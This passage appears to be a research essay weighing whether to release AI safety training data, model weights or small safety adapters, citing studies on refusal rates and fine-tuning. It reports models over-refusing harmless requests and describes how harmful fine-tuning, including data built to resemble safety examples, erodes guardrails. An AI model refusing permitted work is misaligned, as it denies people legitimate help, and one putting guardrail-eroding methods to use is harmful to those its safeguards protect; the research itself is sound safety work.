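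The wording of the refusals may explain part of this. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B answered 24% of the harmless requests in XSTest after training on 1,024 safety examples whose answers only stated a refusal, and 71% when the answers only explained the danger. It answered at most 3% of plainly harmful requests either way. With bare refusals, the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 48% after 256 examples to 16% after 2,048. Releasing the dataset lets anyone rewrite the answers before training, whereas finished weights already reflect the original ones.

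### Fit and ageing

Data written by one model may not suit another. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) finds this problem in a model that reasons about images. Training on another model's answers made the model much safer, but it also led to more needless refusals and moved the model's general writing away from its usual style.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, have each reasoning model write its own safety data. They prompt the model to refuse, then fine-tune it on the traces and answers that pass a safety filter. They report large safety gains in distilled R1 models and Qwen3, while reasoning scores remained competitive. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the whole process took about a seventh as long as reinforcement learning and made the model safer than reinforcement learning did.

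This suggests that a group should publish its requests and filtering rules as well as its finished answers. Users of a similar model could take the answers as they are, and others could generate new ones from the requests. The quality of the new answers would depend on the filter, and ordinary safety filters tend to miss the wavering that makes R1's traces poor training data.

Datasets also go out of date. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, argue that older collections of harmless requests that sound alarming have become too easy for new models. The same models refused an average of 12% of requests in XSTest and 6% in OR-Bench, but 40% in *FalseReject*. The gap is partly by design, because the researchers kept only requests that at least one model refused. They also published 15,000 training examples, including a version with reasoning traces, which could help offset the needless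 refusals that STAR-1 causes.

Weights probably become outdated faster than datasets, though. Someone who has moved from a 2025 model to a 2026 one has little use for a safer copy of the old model, but they can still train the new model on the old data. How well this works varies, as STAR-1's small effect on IBM's Granite model showed.

### Does publishing the data make safety easier to break?

The strongest argument for secrecy comes from the Llama-2 study, published in June 2025. For each later task, its researchers used the model's internal representations to measure how similar each safety example was to the task's data. They trained some versions of the model on the most similar safety examples and others on the least similar, then fine-tuned all of them on the task. The versions trained on the most similar examples were generally less safe afterward, by up to 10.33 percentage points.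 The researchers conclude that developers should keep safety data confidential, because attackers could otherwise build fine-tuning data to match it.

The effect is fairly small but worth taking seriously. With the 7B model and no extra protection, the four gaps on harmless tasks ranged from 3 to 7 points. Each could be due to chance, but all four went in the same direction. One 10-point gap came from the 13B model, but there the versions trained on similar data were already about 6 points less safe on average before the later fine-tune.

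Keeping safety data confidential makes some sense for a company that fine-tunes closed models for customers, since it can inspect what they upload, but it does much less to protect open weights. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the 7B version with the most safety training gave harmful responses 64.0% of the time, so an attacker doesn't need to study the safety data. With 5,000 safety examples, similarity had the opposite effect under this attack, with harmful response rates of 67.0% for the similar set and 69.7% for the dissimilar one.

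Safety data is also hard to keep secret once the weights are public, because a model can produce something quite close to the data it learned from. Fang and colleagues compared substitute data generated by OLMo2 with the model's original safety data, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The answers scored 0.65, while three other safety datasets averaged 0.24.

Keeping safety data secret would most hurt people who fine-tune models for harmless purposes. They need the data to measure how closely it resembles their own, a check that *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* recommends to companies that offer fine-tuning. For open models, the paper's finding supports varied safety data more than secret data, since a publisher can't predict what users will train on next.

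### Releasing both, or a small add-on

A group that has trained a safer model already has both the data and the weights, so publishing both mainly adds the work of checking and documenting them. Having both also makes more methods possible, since replay needs safety examples and the old model's scores, while a safety vector needs the weights. In the Llama-2 experiment, starting from safe weights and mixing in safety data resulted in 2.7% harmful responses after fine-tuning on SAMSum, compared with 29.7% for the weights alone and 17.7% for the data alone.

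A third option is to publish the safety fine-tune as a separate LoRA adapter. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) proposes treating safety as a specialty with its own adapter, like medicine or law. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, was enough for reasoning models, that the middle layers were the best place for it, and that changing only one type of weight matrix in each layer could work better than changing several. In a model with 32 layers, where each of these matrices is 4,000 by 16,000, such an adapter would have 640,000 parameters and take up about 1.3 megabytes at 16 bits each, compared with 14 gigabytes for a full 7B model.

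A file this small is easy to share, and a fine-tuner could attach it again after further training. Simple methods of safety transfer like this one failed in the *ENCHTABLE* tests, which is a reason to check the result before relying on it. The add-on fits only the model it was made for. Anyone who doesn't want the refusals can leave it off, but they could just as easily download the original model.

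Releasing only a safety add-on would serve ordinary users poorly, because many would never attach it. The add-on works better as a supplement to a complete model that already has it merged into the weights, so that people who only want to run the model get the safer version without any extra steps.
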